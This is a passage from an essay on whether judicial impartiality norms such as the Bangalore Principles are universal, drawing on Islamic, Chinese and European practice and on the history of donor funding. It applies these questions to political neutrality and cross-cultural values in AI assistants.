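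A qadi also could not keep his distance from the people he judged. Cases often depended on whether witnesses were honest, and Sawwar ibn Abdallah, another judge in Basra, went door to door at night to ask about one witness. A judge who knew the local people also had obligations to them, especially to his own tribe. From the late eighth century, the caliphs increasingly sent judges to Egypt from outside, mainly to strengthen their own control. These judges had fewer relatives and friends to please, but they had to rely on teams of professional witnesses, who became powerful themselves.

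Jurists looked for a solution in the law of evidence, asking whether a judge who personally knew the truth about a dispute could rule on that basis. The Maliki school said he could not, except in assessing whether witnesses were honest. Abu Hanifa, founder of the Hanafi school, allowed it only in civil claims, and only for facts the judge had learned while in office. These jurists let the judge hear the case but limited his use of what he knew, whereas the Principles remove him from the case.

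The parallel is weakest on independence from the ruler. Hanafi jurists of the ninth and tenth centuries did develop a theory against political interference, as Tillier has shown, and writers told admiring stories about caliphs who sat before a qadi like ordinary litigants. One of these stories is about the caliph al-Mansur in Medina, but in an older account of the same visit, he has the qadi's mule struck on the muzzle because the qadi had not dismounted to greet him. Even according to the appendix, a ruler could remove a just judge under Islamic law if the public welfare required it, for instance to appease a large part of the population. The European judges who reviewed the Bangalore Draft in 2002 had worried about this kind of dependence on public approval.

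### Confucius and the stolen sheep

The appendix leaves out the Chinese text that seems to contradict it most directly. In *Analects* 13.18, the governor of She tells Confucius about an upright man in his country who gave evidence against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that upright people in his own country are different. He says that fathers and sons there cover up for each other, and that uprightness lies in doing so.

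Imperial law reflected this idea. In 66 BC a Han emperor exempted children from punishment for hiding their parents' crimes. The Tang Code of 653 allowed close relatives to conceal each other's offences, except for treason and similar crimes, and made it a capital offence to accuse one's own parents.

The man in the story is a son and a witness, not a judge, which weakens the story as a counter-example to universalism. Mencius, the most influential of Confucius's early followers, did consider the judge's position. A student asked him what would happen if the father of the sage-king Shun committed murder. Mencius answered that the judge would arrest the father and that Shun, although he was king, could not forbid it. Shun would give up his throne, carry his father away in secret and live with him by the sea. Mencius criticises neither the judge for enforcing the law nor Shun for protecting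 his father.

Chinese governments also expected officials to be loyal to their families, and made rules to limit the effects. By the second century AD, "rules of avoidance" barred officials from posts in their home regions and in places they were connected to by marriage. Under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), a county magistrate could not serve in his home province. The Ming and Qing codes also required an official to hand a lawsuit over if one of the parties was a close relative, a relative by marriage, a former teacher or an old enemy. The penalty for failing to do so was forty strokes with a light bamboo.

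This is recusal in almost the modern sense, and more precise than rule 2.5, which does not mention teachers. It also fits the story of the sheep. If the law expects a son to protect his father, it makes no sense to let him try his father's case. Common-law countries make a smaller allowance of the same kind when they excuse people from testifying against a spouse.

China therefore had a rule that also appears in the Principles and, unlike the early Islamic cities, had plenty of other officials who could take over a case. But it had no separate judiciary. The county magistrate who tried cases also collected taxes and kept order, and his superiors could reverse his decisions and punish him for them. China had no real counterpart to independence, the first of the six Bangalore values. According to UNODC, a judge cannot be impartial in an institutional sense without independence. The Chinese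 codes suggest that a government can want its judges to be impartial between two villagers without wanting them to be independent of the government.

### Adjudicators who know the parties

In many traditions a good adjudicator is someone who knows both sides and tries to reconcile them. Umar's letter permits compromise unless it allows what the law forbids. Maimonides, the medieval Jewish scholar whom the appendix quotes on appointing judges, thought it praiseworthy for a judge to begin by asking the parties whether they wanted a judgment or a settlement. Ariel's *Justice in Judgment* compares Jewish and Islamic treatises in which the judge is "a quasi-healer of the pain of litigants" as well as an official. Buddhist monks had a procedure called "covering over with grass" for quarrels so bitter that investigating every offence would make them worse.

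The appendix also describes how Lozi judges asked whether a councillor had behaved as a reasonable councillor should, which included giving a complainant a seat and listening to the grievance. It presents this test as an African forerunner of the common law's reasonable man. But Max Gluckman, an anthropologist who studied Lozi courts in the 1940s, also found that when relatives were in dispute, the judges examined the history of the whole relationship and tried to repair it.

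None of these traditions approves of an adjudicator who favours one side, but they differ from the Principles on whether closeness to the parties is a reason for concern. UNODC's Commentary treats a close friendship with a party as a possible reason to disqualify a judge. In a village where everybody is related, applying that standard would leave nobody to hear the case. People there may also trust a respected elder who knows both families more than a stranger who knows neither. The universalist can answer that distance is only one way to avoid favouritism. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it concedes that the traditions share the value of impartiality without sharing all of the Principles' rules for protecting it.

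### Litigants who were not equals

The more serious objection is that most of these traditions did not regard all litigants as equals. The appendix lists six qualifications for an Islamic judge, including maturity, sanity and "complete freedom". Mawardi's *Ahkam as-Sultaniyya*, an eleventh-century work on government, lists seven, the first being that a judge must be a man. Another is that he must be a Muslim, according to Milestone Documents' *Muhammad al-Mawardi*, a commentary on the same text. The appendix mentions neither. In the classical lists, "complete freedom" excluded slaves, although the phrase sounds like a reference to judicial independence. Jurists disagreed about some of the conditions. Abu Hanifa would have let women judge the kinds of case in which they could testify, and let non-Muslims judge members of their own faith. In practice, Tillier writes, only adult Muslim men of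 good reputation held the office.

Litigants also had unequal standing. The appendix says that a qadi must treat a Muslim and a non-Muslim alike, and in one story Umar decided for a Jew against a Muslim. But non-Muslims could not testify against Muslims, and Ibn al-Qass held that the rule of equal treatment did not apply between a Muslim and a non-Muslim. He reported that the caliph Ali had refused to sit level with a Jewish opponent. In Hindu law, the *Laws of Manu*, which the appendix quotes on the need for virtuous judges, set a fine of 100 coins for a member of the warrior class who insulted a priest, and 50 for a priest who insulted a warrior. A member of the lowest class who insulted a priest faced corporal punishment. Rabbinic courts generally did not accept women as witnesses.

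Universalists have a good reply to part of this, which is that Western law also treated people unequally. For most of the nineteenth century a married woman in England usually could not sue in her own name, and in 1854 California's supreme court ruled that Chinese witnesses could not testify against white defendants. Unequal standing is therefore no reason to think that impartiality was a Western idea. The inequality was also mostly in the law, and a judge can apply an unequal law impartially. A Hindu judge who fined every warrior, whether friend or enemy, 100 coins for the same insult was not showing favour in Narada's sense. People who later demanded equal standing could also appeal to an ideal that their judges already professed.

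The reply does not quite cover Ibn al-Qass, who allowed judges to treat parties unequally in the courtroom itself. It also narrows the universalist claim considerably. The fifth Bangalore value forbids judges to show bias on grounds such as sex, religion and caste. These traditions ranked people on those same grounds, and some countries' laws still do. The historical evidence supports a widely shared idea that a judge should not favour one party over another of the same standing, but not a shared idea of who has the same standing. The appendix is therefore much better evidence for impartiality, the second value, than for equality.

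### What the universalist view implies for AI

Even this narrower claim would matter to AI developers. A company that trains its assistant to consider both sides of a dispute and address both in the same tone is not simply exporting American manners. Al-Khassaf would have understood the complaint that an assistant was warmer to one side than to the other. The objection that a developer's norms are Western is therefore weaker against this norm than against, for example, a norm of equality between the sexes, however good the reasons for that norm may be.

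A shared dislike of favouritism would still leave developers with hard choices, such as whether to treat people identically or give the weaker party more help. Tradition attributes to Umar a second letter, addressed to Muawiya, which tells the judge to bring the weak litigant closer "so that his heart grows firm and his tongue is loosened", in Tillier's version. Tillier suspects that jurists in the Iraqi city of Kufa once disagreed about this, before the supporters of strict equality won. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each ask the same assistant about their lease. It could give both the same explanation or explain more to the one who knows less law, and there is respectable precedent for either policy.

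Developers would also have to decide when an assistant is acting as a judge. A user who wants help defending his father is asking for something closer to a son's loyalty or a lawyer's advice, and hardly any tradition expects sons or lawyers to be neutral. Impartiality norms fit much better when a user asks who is right in a quarrel or what to think about a disputed border.

In one respect the qadi is a better model for an assistant than the modern judge is, because he had no colleague to take over a case, and an assistant usually can't pass a question to a colleague either. The jurists who wrote for qadis had to find ways to make a judge fair without removing him from the case, such as drawing lots for the order of hearing and limiting his use of private knowledge. An assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations also has a kind of private knowledge, and its developer could restrict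 when it may use that knowledge to decide who is right.

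## The view that agreement stops at general values

A sceptic can accept that every tradition condemns favouritism and still doubt that the judges at The Hague agreed on much. On this view, they agreed on words such as "impartiality" and "dignity", and wherever their countries' practices differed, they chose wording loose enough for everyone to carry on as before. This would undermine premise 2 of the argument from precedent, that the shared values guide how judges behave, because judges who already comply with the text have no reason to change.

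The best evidence comes from the rules where national practice differed, because the Judicial Integrity Group's record of the Hague meeting shows how the judges handled each one.

### Politics

The Bangalore Draft was strict about politics. It required judges, on appointment, to "cease all partisan political activity or involvement". It also barred them from joining parties, raising political funds, attending political gatherings, contributing to parties or campaigns, and taking part publicly in partisan controversies. Without such rules, a litigant who supports one party might wonder whether a judge who belongs to another is biased, and many judges in common-law countries have had time to become politically active before they join the bench.

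The working party of the Consultative Council of European Judges replied that these were common-law principles and that there was "no general international consensus" behind them. Switzerland elected its judges on the basis of party membership. In some other countries judges could sit on a local council while still hearing cases, or enter parliament with their judicial status suspended. The working party thought each country should decide how to balance a judge's freedom of opinion against the need for neutrality. Defenders of the Swiss system add that judges have political views anyway, and that dividing the seats among the parties stops any one of them from controlling the court.

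The Hague judges replaced the Draft's political rules, including every specific ban, with rule 4.6. It gives judges freedom of expression, belief, association and assembly "like any other citizen", provided they preserve the dignity of their office and the impartiality and independence of the judiciary. An English judge who has left her party and a Swiss judge who pays dues to his party can both say they comply.

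National practice still varies about as much as it did in 2002. The Swiss parliament elects federal judges for six-year terms, roughly in proportion to the parties' strength, and in 2021 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to choose them by lot. German judges may join a party if their political activity does not endanger confidence in their independence. French judges may also join a party and sit on a local council outside their court's area. In England, salaried judges must cut their ties with parties. US federal judges may not give money to parties or attend their events, but voters in Texas and several other states elect judges on party tickets. The Draft's footnotes cite Texas repeatedly, though not for the rules on politics.

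Civil-law countries also differ among themselves on judges' political activity, so the division is not simply between common law and civil law. In a 2022 opinion, reprinted in the CCJE's *Collection of Opinions Nos. 15 to 28*, the council reported on a survey of its member states, nearly all of which have civil-law systems. Most of those that replied barred judges from party membership and all political activity. Some let judges hold political office while on leave, and some let them do so alongside their judicial work. The Draft's ban was closer to ordinary European practice than the working party's comments suggest, but such bans were still not universal.

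The ban returned in the 2007 Commentary, the official guide to the rules, five years after the judges had removed it from the rules themselves. According to the Commentary, "all partisan political activity and association should cease" when a judge takes office, and a judge may not sit in a national parliament or on a local council. The matter remained unsettled in 2022, when the CCJE's opinion cited the Commentary on parliaments and councils but, three paragraphs later, advised judges who hold a part-time political mandate on how to behave.

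### Parties' consent

Suppose a judge owns shares in a company that is suing a supplier, and both sides are happy for the judge to continue. Under the Draft, the judge could disclose the interest on the record and stay on the case if the parties, without the judge's involvement, agreed in writing or on the record. The common-law argument for this is that recusal protects the parties, so they should be free to waive that protection and avoid the cost of starting again before another judge.

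The working party pointed out that several civil-law countries had no such rule, and some of its members thought it "positively inappropriate". The argument for their view is that the public also has an interest in impartial courts, and two litigants cannot waive that interest. The Hague judges deleted the rule without replacing it.

The Commentary then gave both answers in one paragraph. It first said that a judge who ought to withdraw would not be justified in staying, even with the parties' consent. Two sentences later it acknowledged that "in most countries" properly informed parties can formally waive the objection.

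In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. US federal law lets parties waive an objection based only on appearances, but not one based on a financial interest, so it would not let the shareholding judge stay. English courts accept a waiver from a party who knew all the relevant facts. German law excludes some judges, such as one married to a party, even if the parties agree to keep them. But a German litigant who knows of a less serious ground and goes ahead with the hearing loses the right to object. French and Swiss litigants must also object promptly or lose the right, so on the Continent silence can have much the same effect as consent in England.

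The judges at The Hague could perhaps have agreed that parties may waive lesser conflicts of interest but not the most serious ones. But time was short, and deleting the draft rule on consent was quicker. The resulting gap in the text shows that the judges did not reach agreement, but they may not have tried very hard, which counts against the sceptic's view that agreement stops at general values.

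### The duty to sit

The Draft also stated that judges who had no reason to withdraw had a duty to do their work, and that "litigants do not have a right to choose a judge". The working party had no comment on this rule, but the Hague judges deleted it without recording a reason.

The duty to sit has a mixed history in the United States. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the source of the Commentary's remark about blank slates, Justice William Rehnquist refused to withdraw, partly because he thought the duty to sit was as strong as the duty to step aside. Congress changed the law two years later, partly so that judges would no longer resolve close questions about withdrawal by staying on the case.

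German law deals with the same problem through the way it organises the courts. The constitution guarantees everyone their "lawful judge", so courts must allocate cases by rules fixed in advance. A German judge who sees a reason to withdraw reports it, and colleagues decide whether the judge should sit. English and American judges usually decide for themselves, and French and Swiss judges can step aside on their own initiative. A German judge has less choice about sitting than an American one. Civil-law judges may have thought that the duty belonged in a procedural code rather than a statement of ethics, though nobody recorded this.

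Most of the deleted rule's content survives elsewhere. The Commentary's notes on rule 2.3, which is meant to keep withdrawals rare, state that a judge "must be available" to decide cases and warn that frequent withdrawals burden colleagues and may lead litigants to think they can pick their judge. However, the notes recommend withdrawal if there is real doubt. This example gives the sceptic little support, because the legal systems differ mainly in who decides and are trying to prevent nearly the same things.

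### Courts that decide together

The Draft required judges to be independent of their colleagues "within the judge's own court" in decisions they were obliged to make independently. The working party feared that judges in countries with a strong tradition of deciding collectively might misunderstand this requirement.

In France, a panel of judges deliberates in secret and issues one judgment in the name of the court, so the losing party never learns whether a judge disagreed. In English and American appeal courts, a judge who disagrees can publish a dissent under their own name. Each side can defend its practice by appealing to independence. Secrecy protects French judges because a minister cannot punish them for a secret vote, while signed opinions spare English and American judges from putting their names to reasoning they reject. This is a strong example for the sceptic because the same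 value supports opposite rules.

The Hague judges removed the words "within the judge's own court" and kept the rest. The resulting rule, 1.4, is close to circular, since it requires judges to be independent in decisions they must make independently and leaves each country to say which decisions those are. Both German and Swiss practice fit the rule. Germany keeps deliberations secret but lets judges of its constitutional court publish dissents. Switzerland's highest court sometimes debates and votes in public when its judges disagree.

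Rule 1.4 still has some force. The Commentary explains that differences in rank must never interfere with a judge's freedom to decide, and that each member of an appeal panel is responsible for their own decision. A court president who orders a junior colleague to convict breaks the rule in both Paris and London.

### Contact with the media

The working party described two ways courts deal with reporters. Common-law judges traditionally do not speak to the media about their own cases or anyone else's, and reporters rely on open hearings and public records. In countries where court files are secret, each court may appoint one judge to tell the press where a case stands. The difference is mostly practical, since a court that closes its files needs another way to inform the public.

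The working party wanted the Draft to deal with the media more specifically, but the Hague judges added nothing. In 2007 the Commentary adopted most of the working party's paragraphs with small changes. The working party had said that judges could generally comment on a point of law from a past case but not on the evidence or the findings of fact. The Commentary is less definite, noting that judges hold different views and that "absolute rules cannot be laid down".

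States still differ on what judges may say in public. Most of those the CCJE surveyed in 2022 forbid or discourage judges from commenting on pending cases. Some extend this to decided cases, while others make an exception for academic work. The council thinks judges may comment respectfully on other judges' decided cases but should not defend their own rulings in the media, even if provoked. In its 2024 opinion on discipline, it noted that judges may post politically controversial opinions on social media in one country but not in another, and attributed such differences to culture.

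National arrangements for informing the press also differ. German courts usually appoint a judge as press officer, while the English judiciary and Switzerland's highest court have press staff. In French criminal cases, the prosecutor makes most of the statements to the press. US federal judges must not comment publicly on the merits of a case pending in any court. The only thing all five countries rule out is a judge arguing a pending case in the newspapers, which rule 2.4 already forbids.

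### Discipline

Career judges join young and rise through grades. Many civil-law countries discipline them much like civil servants, with penalties for minor as well as serious faults. Common-law countries traditionally made senior judges very hard to remove and provided no lesser penalty, because a government could use the power to fine judges to put pressure on them.

A 2002 table by the Consultative Council of European Judges shows how much sanctions for judges differed between countries. Germany listed a reprimand, a fine, a pay cut, a transfer and removal. French penalties ranged from a reprimand on the judge's file to removal. In the United Kingdom the only sanction was removal, which was "extremely rare", and in Ireland only parliament could impose it. The entry for Switzerland was "Switzerland is not concerned", perhaps because Swiss judges had to stand for re-election.

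The Principles specify no penalties, so they don't require any of these systems to change. The countries have since made their systems more alike on their own. A 2005 act allows the head of the judiciary in England to issue formal warnings and reprimands with a minister's agreement. In the United States, only Congress can remove federal judges, but councils of judges can reprimand them or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. France and Germany still have graded penalties, and Swiss federal judges still face re-election.

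Europe now has something like a standard on judicial discipline, two decades after the Hague meeting. In its 2024 opinion, the CCJE reported that most states have a closed list of sanctions, and it recommended dismissal only as a last resort. It opposes pay cuts, which Germany and several other states had listed as a sanction in 2002. It also insists that an ethics code "should not be used as a tool for disciplining judges", which would let a judge ignore much of the Principles without formal consequences.

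### Incompletely theorized agreements

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked in his Tanner Lectures how law is possible among people who sharply disagree about basic values. Much of his answer is that they make "incompletely theorized agreements", settling one level of a question and leaving another open.

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes two kinds of incompletely theorized agreement. People may agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, without agreeing on what it covers, or they may agree on a particular practice without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, a devout Christian and an atheist economist might both want shops to close on Sundays, one to honour the Sabbath and the other to give workers a common day off. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) argues that well-functioning legal systems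 often rely on agreement about particulars. When people in a legal dispute disagree about an abstraction, they "move to a level of greater particularity".

On politics, by contrast, the Hague judges disagreed about whether judges could belong to parties, so they settled on the general value of dignity. Sunstein regards such abstract agreements as crucial to constitution-making. But a country with a constitution usually has a court that decides, case by case, what the abstract words mean. No international court interprets rule 4.6. The Commentary is the nearest substitute, and states that disagree with it can ignore it.

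But the sceptic's account does not fit the recusal rule. The Draft's three examples of when a judge must withdraw entered the Principles almost unchanged, and the working party had not objected to them. Judges can also accept the test of apparent bias for any one of the reasons the Commentary gives, without agreeing on which matters most, which is the kind of agreement on particulars that Sunstein describes. So the judges agreed on some exact rules about money and former clients, though they could not agree on any about party membership.

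### What rule 4.6 forbids everywhere

Defenders of the Principles reply that a generally worded rule, such as one against undignified behaviour, may be vague but still excludes some conduct. This can be tested by looking for something that rule 4.6 forbids in every country.

Rule 4.6 adds little to what the other rules already forbid in every country. It can't forbid party membership everywhere, because Switzerland, Germany and France all allow it. Nor can it forbid giving money to a party, which Swiss judges customarily do, or holding a seat on a local council. A judge who told a party rally how she would decide a pending case would break rule 4.6 anywhere, but rule 2.4 already forbids that. The same is true of a judge who campaigned against a politician and then presided at his trial, which rule 2.5 already forbids. Rule 4.6 might by itself forbid political abuse so crude that it disgraces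 the office even though it has no bearing on any case, but countries would disagree about how crude it had to be.

Even the Commentary is not fully consistent here. It warns that a judge who publicly criticises the government will not appear impartial. Four paragraphs later, it allows that a judge with a strong moral conviction might join a vigil or sign a petition against a war and then withdraw from any case that raises the issue, even though opposing a war usually involves criticising the government fighting it.

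The defenders' better argument is that rule 4.6 limits the complaints people can make about a judge's politics. A critic has to show damage to the dignity of the office or to the judiciary's impartiality or independence, not just that the judge joined a party the critic opposes. A government that punished judges for supporting the opposition but left its own supporters alone would struggle to justify this under 4.6. This protection is useful, particularly where governments are hostile to the courts, but it is much less than the Draft was meant to achieve.

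### Two neutral assistants

Suppose two companies each instruct their AI assistant to be politically neutral, and a user asks both whether it is right to ban teachers from wearing religious symbols. The first assistant explains what the law forbids, presents the arguments on each side and declines to give an opinion. The second weighs the same arguments and concludes that the ban probably goes too far, but explains why reasonable people support it.

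Both companies can say that their assistant followed the instruction. The first can argue that a system with millions of users should not push them all in one direction. The second can argue that neutrality means judging both sides' arguments by the same standard. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on responsible AI, argues that each way of measuring "political neutrality" represents one person's or group's understanding of it. If a test counted expressed opinions, the first assistant would pass and the second would fail. Both might pass a test of whether they examined each side equally carefully.

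The instruction does rule out an assistant that praises the ban to a supporter and condemns it to an opponent, since neither company would understand that as neutral. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects to such mirroring on the grounds that real conflicts of value should be visible to the people discussing them. Mirroring is also easy to test for by asking the assistant the same question as two different users, but the test cannot show which company's understanding of neutrality is right.

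The two companies might get further by discussing particular cases, as Sunstein advises. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposes incompletely theorized agreements as a basis for cooperation between people worried about AI's near-term effects and those worried about its long-term effects. The companies could likewise agree, without first agreeing on what neutrality is, that an assistant should describe the ban the same way to everyone and should not drop a conclusion just because the user is annoyed.

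## The view that the norms were exported

Nihal Jayawickrama, the coordinator of the Judicial Integrity Group, said it was "owned and driven by its members", but foreign aid paid for its meetings. Some critics of legal aid programmes see this as the usual pattern, in which a few rich countries decide what a good judge is, and aid money and English-speaking lawyers spread the idea abroad. If the Principles spread this way, premise 1 of the argument from precedent is much weaker, because judges who agree under the same influence have not reached the same view independently.

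### Money and lawyers

Transparency International's Berlin office could not finance the first meeting, in Vienna in 2000, so the UN's crime-prevention centre did. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) then paid for nearly all the work of producing the text. According to the Judicial Integrity Group, this included research, drafting, consultation, translations, and the meetings in Bangalore and The Hague. Transparency International's London office administered the money, and a DFID adviser attended both meetings.

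The UN crime office funded the meetings of 2003, 2005 and 2007, although the group's history also credits a British grant for the 2003 meeting. Germany's aid agency, then called GTZ, supported the group from 2006 and paid for research on the Commentary and for the meetings of 2010 and 2012.

Jayawickrama was frank about this dependence. In his opening speech at Bangalore, printed in the Judicial Integrity Group's *The Record of the Second Meeting* (2001), he criticised the standard approaches that many donors "indiscriminately offer to recipient countries". A few sentences later he said the meeting would not have happened without DFID.

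The record shows no donor proposing or vetoing a rule, but it is short and rarely reports who said what. Donors could also have influenced the project by choosing to fund it. A UN expert suggested in 2004 that judges' low salaries may encourage bribery. A code of conduct costs far less than raising their salaries, and it treats corruption mainly as a problem of judges' behavior.

The organisers came from a fairly small English-speaking network. Jeremy Pope of Transparency International had run the legal division of the Commonwealth Secretariat, which serves an association of mostly former British colonies. Pope, Michael Kirby and P. N. Bhagwati had already started a series of Commonwealth meetings on human rights law in Bangalore. In a speech published by the High Court of Australia, Kirby called the judges' project "the UN-TI initiative", giving the two organisations more credit than they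 receive in the group's own description.

The American Bar Association (ABA) did more to distribute the text than to write it. It arranged translations of the Draft and used the Principles as the authoritative text in its judicial ethics programmes in Central Europe, Eurasia and Africa.

### Counting the footnotes

The footnotes to the Bangalore Draft name codes with similar rules, so a reader can use them to check how American the text was. The copy that the Consultative Council of European Judges printed in 2002 and the group's record of the Bangalore meeting contain the same rules but different versions of the footnotes.

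The two copies, for example, give different sources for the rule that a judge may not practise law while in office, which survives as rule 4.12 of the Principles. The footnote in the European copy lists Washington, Virginia, Texas, Iowa, Tanzania, Alaska and Nigeria, so five of the seven sources are American states. The footnote in the group's copy lists the ABA's model code, two American states and eight African and Asian countries, among them Kenya, Malaysia and Zambia. The rule therefore looks mainly American in the European copy but already widely adopted around the world in the group's copy.

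The table counts every mention of the five American states against every mention of a national code from Africa or Asia.

| Value in the Draft | European copy: US states to African and Asian codes | Group's copy: US states to African and Asian codes |
|---|---|---|
| Propriety | 52 to 25 | 27 to 73 |
| Independence | 3 to 0 | 2 to 2 |
| Integrity | 0 to 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Impartiality | 17 to 9 | 8 to 21 |
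| Equality | 12 to 3 | 7 to 12 |
| Competence and diligence | 16 to 6 | 5 to 20 |
| Total | 100 to 44 | 49 to 133 |

The European copy seems to be the earlier one. It repeatedly cites Alaska, Texas and Washington, none of which is on the Draft's list of sources. The group's copy omits these states, except for Texas and Washington in a single footnote. Someone probably revised the footnotes to match the list and missed one.

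Neither total proves much about where the rules came from. The footnotes begin with "cf" ("compare"), so they point to similar rules without showing which one the drafter copied. The five American states are also not independent sources. According to the American Judicature Society's *Ethical Standards for Judges*, state codes are local adaptations of the ABA's model code. The group's copy cites that model in 31 of its 55 footnotes, so it does not really show less American influence.

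Some of the African codes may have the same source. Tanzania and Nigeria account for 27 of the 44 African and Asian mentions in the European copy, and 26 of those 27 share a footnote with an American state. Borrowing from an American text would explain this pattern, though similar problems could also have led to similar rules.

Canada is not in the table, but it may have mattered more than any American state. In the European copy, its ethical principles are the only source cited for 12 rules, including the one that makes recusal depend on what a reasonable, fair-minded and informed person might believe. Neither copy cites a national code from continental Europe, Latin America or the Arab world. The footnotes are better evidence that the Draft came from the common-law world than that it came from the United States.

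### The case against exporting law

Lawyers had been exporting legal systems long before DFID existed. *The Third Moment in Law and Development Theory* (Trubek and Santos, 2006) mentions English Utilitarians who tried to apply Jeremy Bentham's ideas in British India. In the 1960s the United States sent lawyers to Latin America, Africa and Asia to modernise legal education and institutions. David Trubek, who worked for the US aid agency USAID in Brazil, later called himself a former "legal missionary" in the title of a memoir.

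He became one of the movement's best-known critics. In *Scholars in Self-Estrangement* (1974), he and Marc Galanter argued that American reformers had taken an idealised picture of their own country, which the paper called "liberal legalism", as a model for everyone. In this picture, the state makes rules through open political competition, independent courts apply them equally, and citizens can use the courts to restrain officials. Where a small elite controlled the state, better-trained lawyers and more efficient courts could make that elite more effective.

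Rule-of-law aid revived after the Cold War, when it seemed to offer a remedy for corruption, crime and slow growth. In *Rule of Law Temptations*, Carothers recalls describing its appeal as that of "an elixir of transitions". In *Promoting the Rule of Law Abroad* (2003), he complains that the field worked from a "disturbingly thin base of knowledge" about why the work mattered, how legal change happens and what its effects are. Linn Hammergren, who had worked on judicial reform for USAID and the World Bank, found a similar problem in Latin America. Reformers there had set up judicial councils, partly on European models, to protect judges from politicians, but often hadn't agreed on what the councils were for. The results were frequently disappointing.

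In *Mythmaking in the Rule of Law Orthodoxy*, Upham (2002) added that the version of the rule of law that donors promote does not necessarily exist in rich countries either. The Draft, for example, barred judges from party politics and cited two American states in support, while voters in other states were choosing judges on party tickets. Upham also warned that a standard template can damage the ways people already settle disputes, which matters where the best adjudicator is an elder who knows both families.

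The best-known statistical evidence comes from Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard, who compared 49 countries in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003). They distinguished countries that had developed their own formal legal order from those that had imported one, and asked whether the importing countries had adapted the foreign law or had people who already knew its basic principles. Importing countries with neither advantage scored worse on measures such as the efficiency of courts and the control of corruption. How a country imported its law mattered more than whether the law was English, French or German.

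These results fit the critics' case, but they concern whole legal systems, many imported in the nineteenth century, rather than codes of conduct. They also depend on the researchers' own judgment of which countries had adapted their law. Still, if imported law works because it is adapted, the loose wording that looked like a weakness in rule 4.6 may be useful, because it leaves national judges room to adapt the rule.

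A case from Georgia shows how an exported code can be misused. *Modeling the American Lawyer Regulation System* (Moliterno, 2011) describes a large export of American legal ethics codes, run mostly by the ABA and funded extensively by USAID. Moliterno, who had taken part in several of the projects, visited Tbilisi in March 2011 and looked into a story that the government was using a new judicial ethics law, modelled on the ABA's code, to control judges. He reports the story as true but gives no details of particular cases. European judges had feared something similar in 2002, when they objected that the Bangalore Draft made every breach look like a reason for discipline.

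### How well the charge fits the Principles

Moliterno himself calls the Principles a "notable exception" to this pattern and "a genuinely international amalgam". He accepts that American codes "figured prominently" in the drafting. He also points out that the Principles are broad enough for a country to adopt alongside a detailed American code.

Defenders can add that the founding members were chief justices from Africa and Asia who wanted help with a problem in their own courts. Jayawickrama cited a survey in one Asian country in which 63 per cent of people involved in litigation said they had paid a bribe to a court official or to the opponent's lawyer. At the 2005 meeting, Kenya's chief justice reported that people there asked, "why pay a lawyer when you can buy the judge?" It is hard to believe that Kenyans needed British officials to make them want honest judges.

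Some of the rules came from Asia too. Both copies of the Draft cite India for four consecutive rules on propriety, and Bangladesh as well for three of them. Neither copy cites an American code for any of the four. The rules require judges to accept restrictions that ordinary citizens might find burdensome, to be careful about friendships with lawyers, to stay out of cases where a relative represents a party, and to keep lawyers from using the judge's home to meet clients. All four stayed in the text at The Hague, and the last two became stricter.

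In the European copy, only American codes support the rules on character witnesses, raising money for charity, payment for outside work, and taxes. The Hague judges dropped all four rules. The final text is therefore less American than the Draft, and the judges who changed it came mainly from civil-law countries. This is the best evidence against the view that the signatories simply accepted what the donors' lawyers gave them.

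The critic can answer that a rule taken from an Indian source may itself have been exported to India earlier. The chief justices who formed the group came from eight countries, all of which except Nepal had once been under British rule. The Draft cites India for the rule that justice must not only be done but "must also be seen to be done", but the phrase goes back to an English judgment of 1924. The footnotes show where Jayawickrama found a rule, which may not be where it originated.

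But Indian judges have used that phrase for generations, and it would be odd to say it isn't theirs. The legal historian Alan Watson argued that most legal change happens through borrowing, in Europe as much as anywhere. Scotland's judges drew on the Principles for their own guidance in 2010, when no aid agency was in a position to pressure them.

In a 2005 report quoted by the Judicial Integrity Group, the ABA said that its work had shown a need "for greater reliance on international standards" instead of principles borrowed from one country's legal system. This conclusion carries some weight because it went somewhat against the ABA's interest in promoting its own model code. But the ABA also said in the report that the Philippines had difficulty applying a code almost identical to the Principles, and that the ABA stepped in to help. Adopting an international text therefore did not remove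 the need for American assistance. According to Moliterno, the export of American codes was still vigorous six years later.

The charge that the norms were exported weakens the claim that judges everywhere had already reached the same norms independently. It does much less to weaken the claim that judges could come to share those norms, because people can freely accept an idea that someone else had first. Step 4 of the argument, that one set of norms "could" serve AI assistants everywhere, depends only on the second claim.

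### The aid cuts of 2025

If judges follow these norms only while foreigners pay for the training, the norms should fade when the money stops. In January 2025 the US government froze most foreign aid. In March it announced it had cancelled 83 per cent of USAID's programmes, and in July the agency stopped administering foreign aid. The ABA was among the organisations that sued over the freeze.

The effect of the American cuts on judicial integrity programmes is still unclear. The cuts are also an imperfect test because the main funders of the Principles were Britain, the UN and Germany, although Britain merged DFID into its foreign ministry in 2020 and announced large aid cuts of its own in 2025. The American cuts threaten training and advice more than the rules, since a code issued by a supreme court stays in force when a grant ends. A better test will be whether courts that relied on American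 help keep teaching and enforcing their codes.

The group's history suggests that the Principles depend less on continued donor funding than the group's related work does. The Principles continued to spread after DFID's main funding ended in 2003. But in 2012 the group agreed to develop a way to monitor whether national judiciaries complied, and hoped that the Siemens Integrity Initiative, a corporate fund, would support a larger programme. The application failed, and the group did not meet again until 2020.

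### Exported values in AI

Critics of AI companies make a similar charge. A few American and Chinese firms train most of the assistants that people use in countries such as Kenya and Peru, and they decide what counts as a fair answer before anyone there has used the product. One version of this charge is the complaint in Lawfare that Anthropic's constitution is "WEIRD". Chinese rules issued in 2023 also require generative AI offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values", so a Kenyan who asks a Chinese assistant about Taiwan may get an answer shaped by Chinese censorship.

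The charge is in one respect stronger against AI norms than it was against the Principles. A national judiciary had to decide to adopt the Principles, and could rewrite them first. No Kenyan institution has to approve an assistant's norms before Kenyans start using it. Users can switch to a competitor, but they probably choose an assistant because it is cheap or good at its job, rather than for its norms. Some companies publish models that others can retrain and so adapt locally, but only people with the skill and money can do this.

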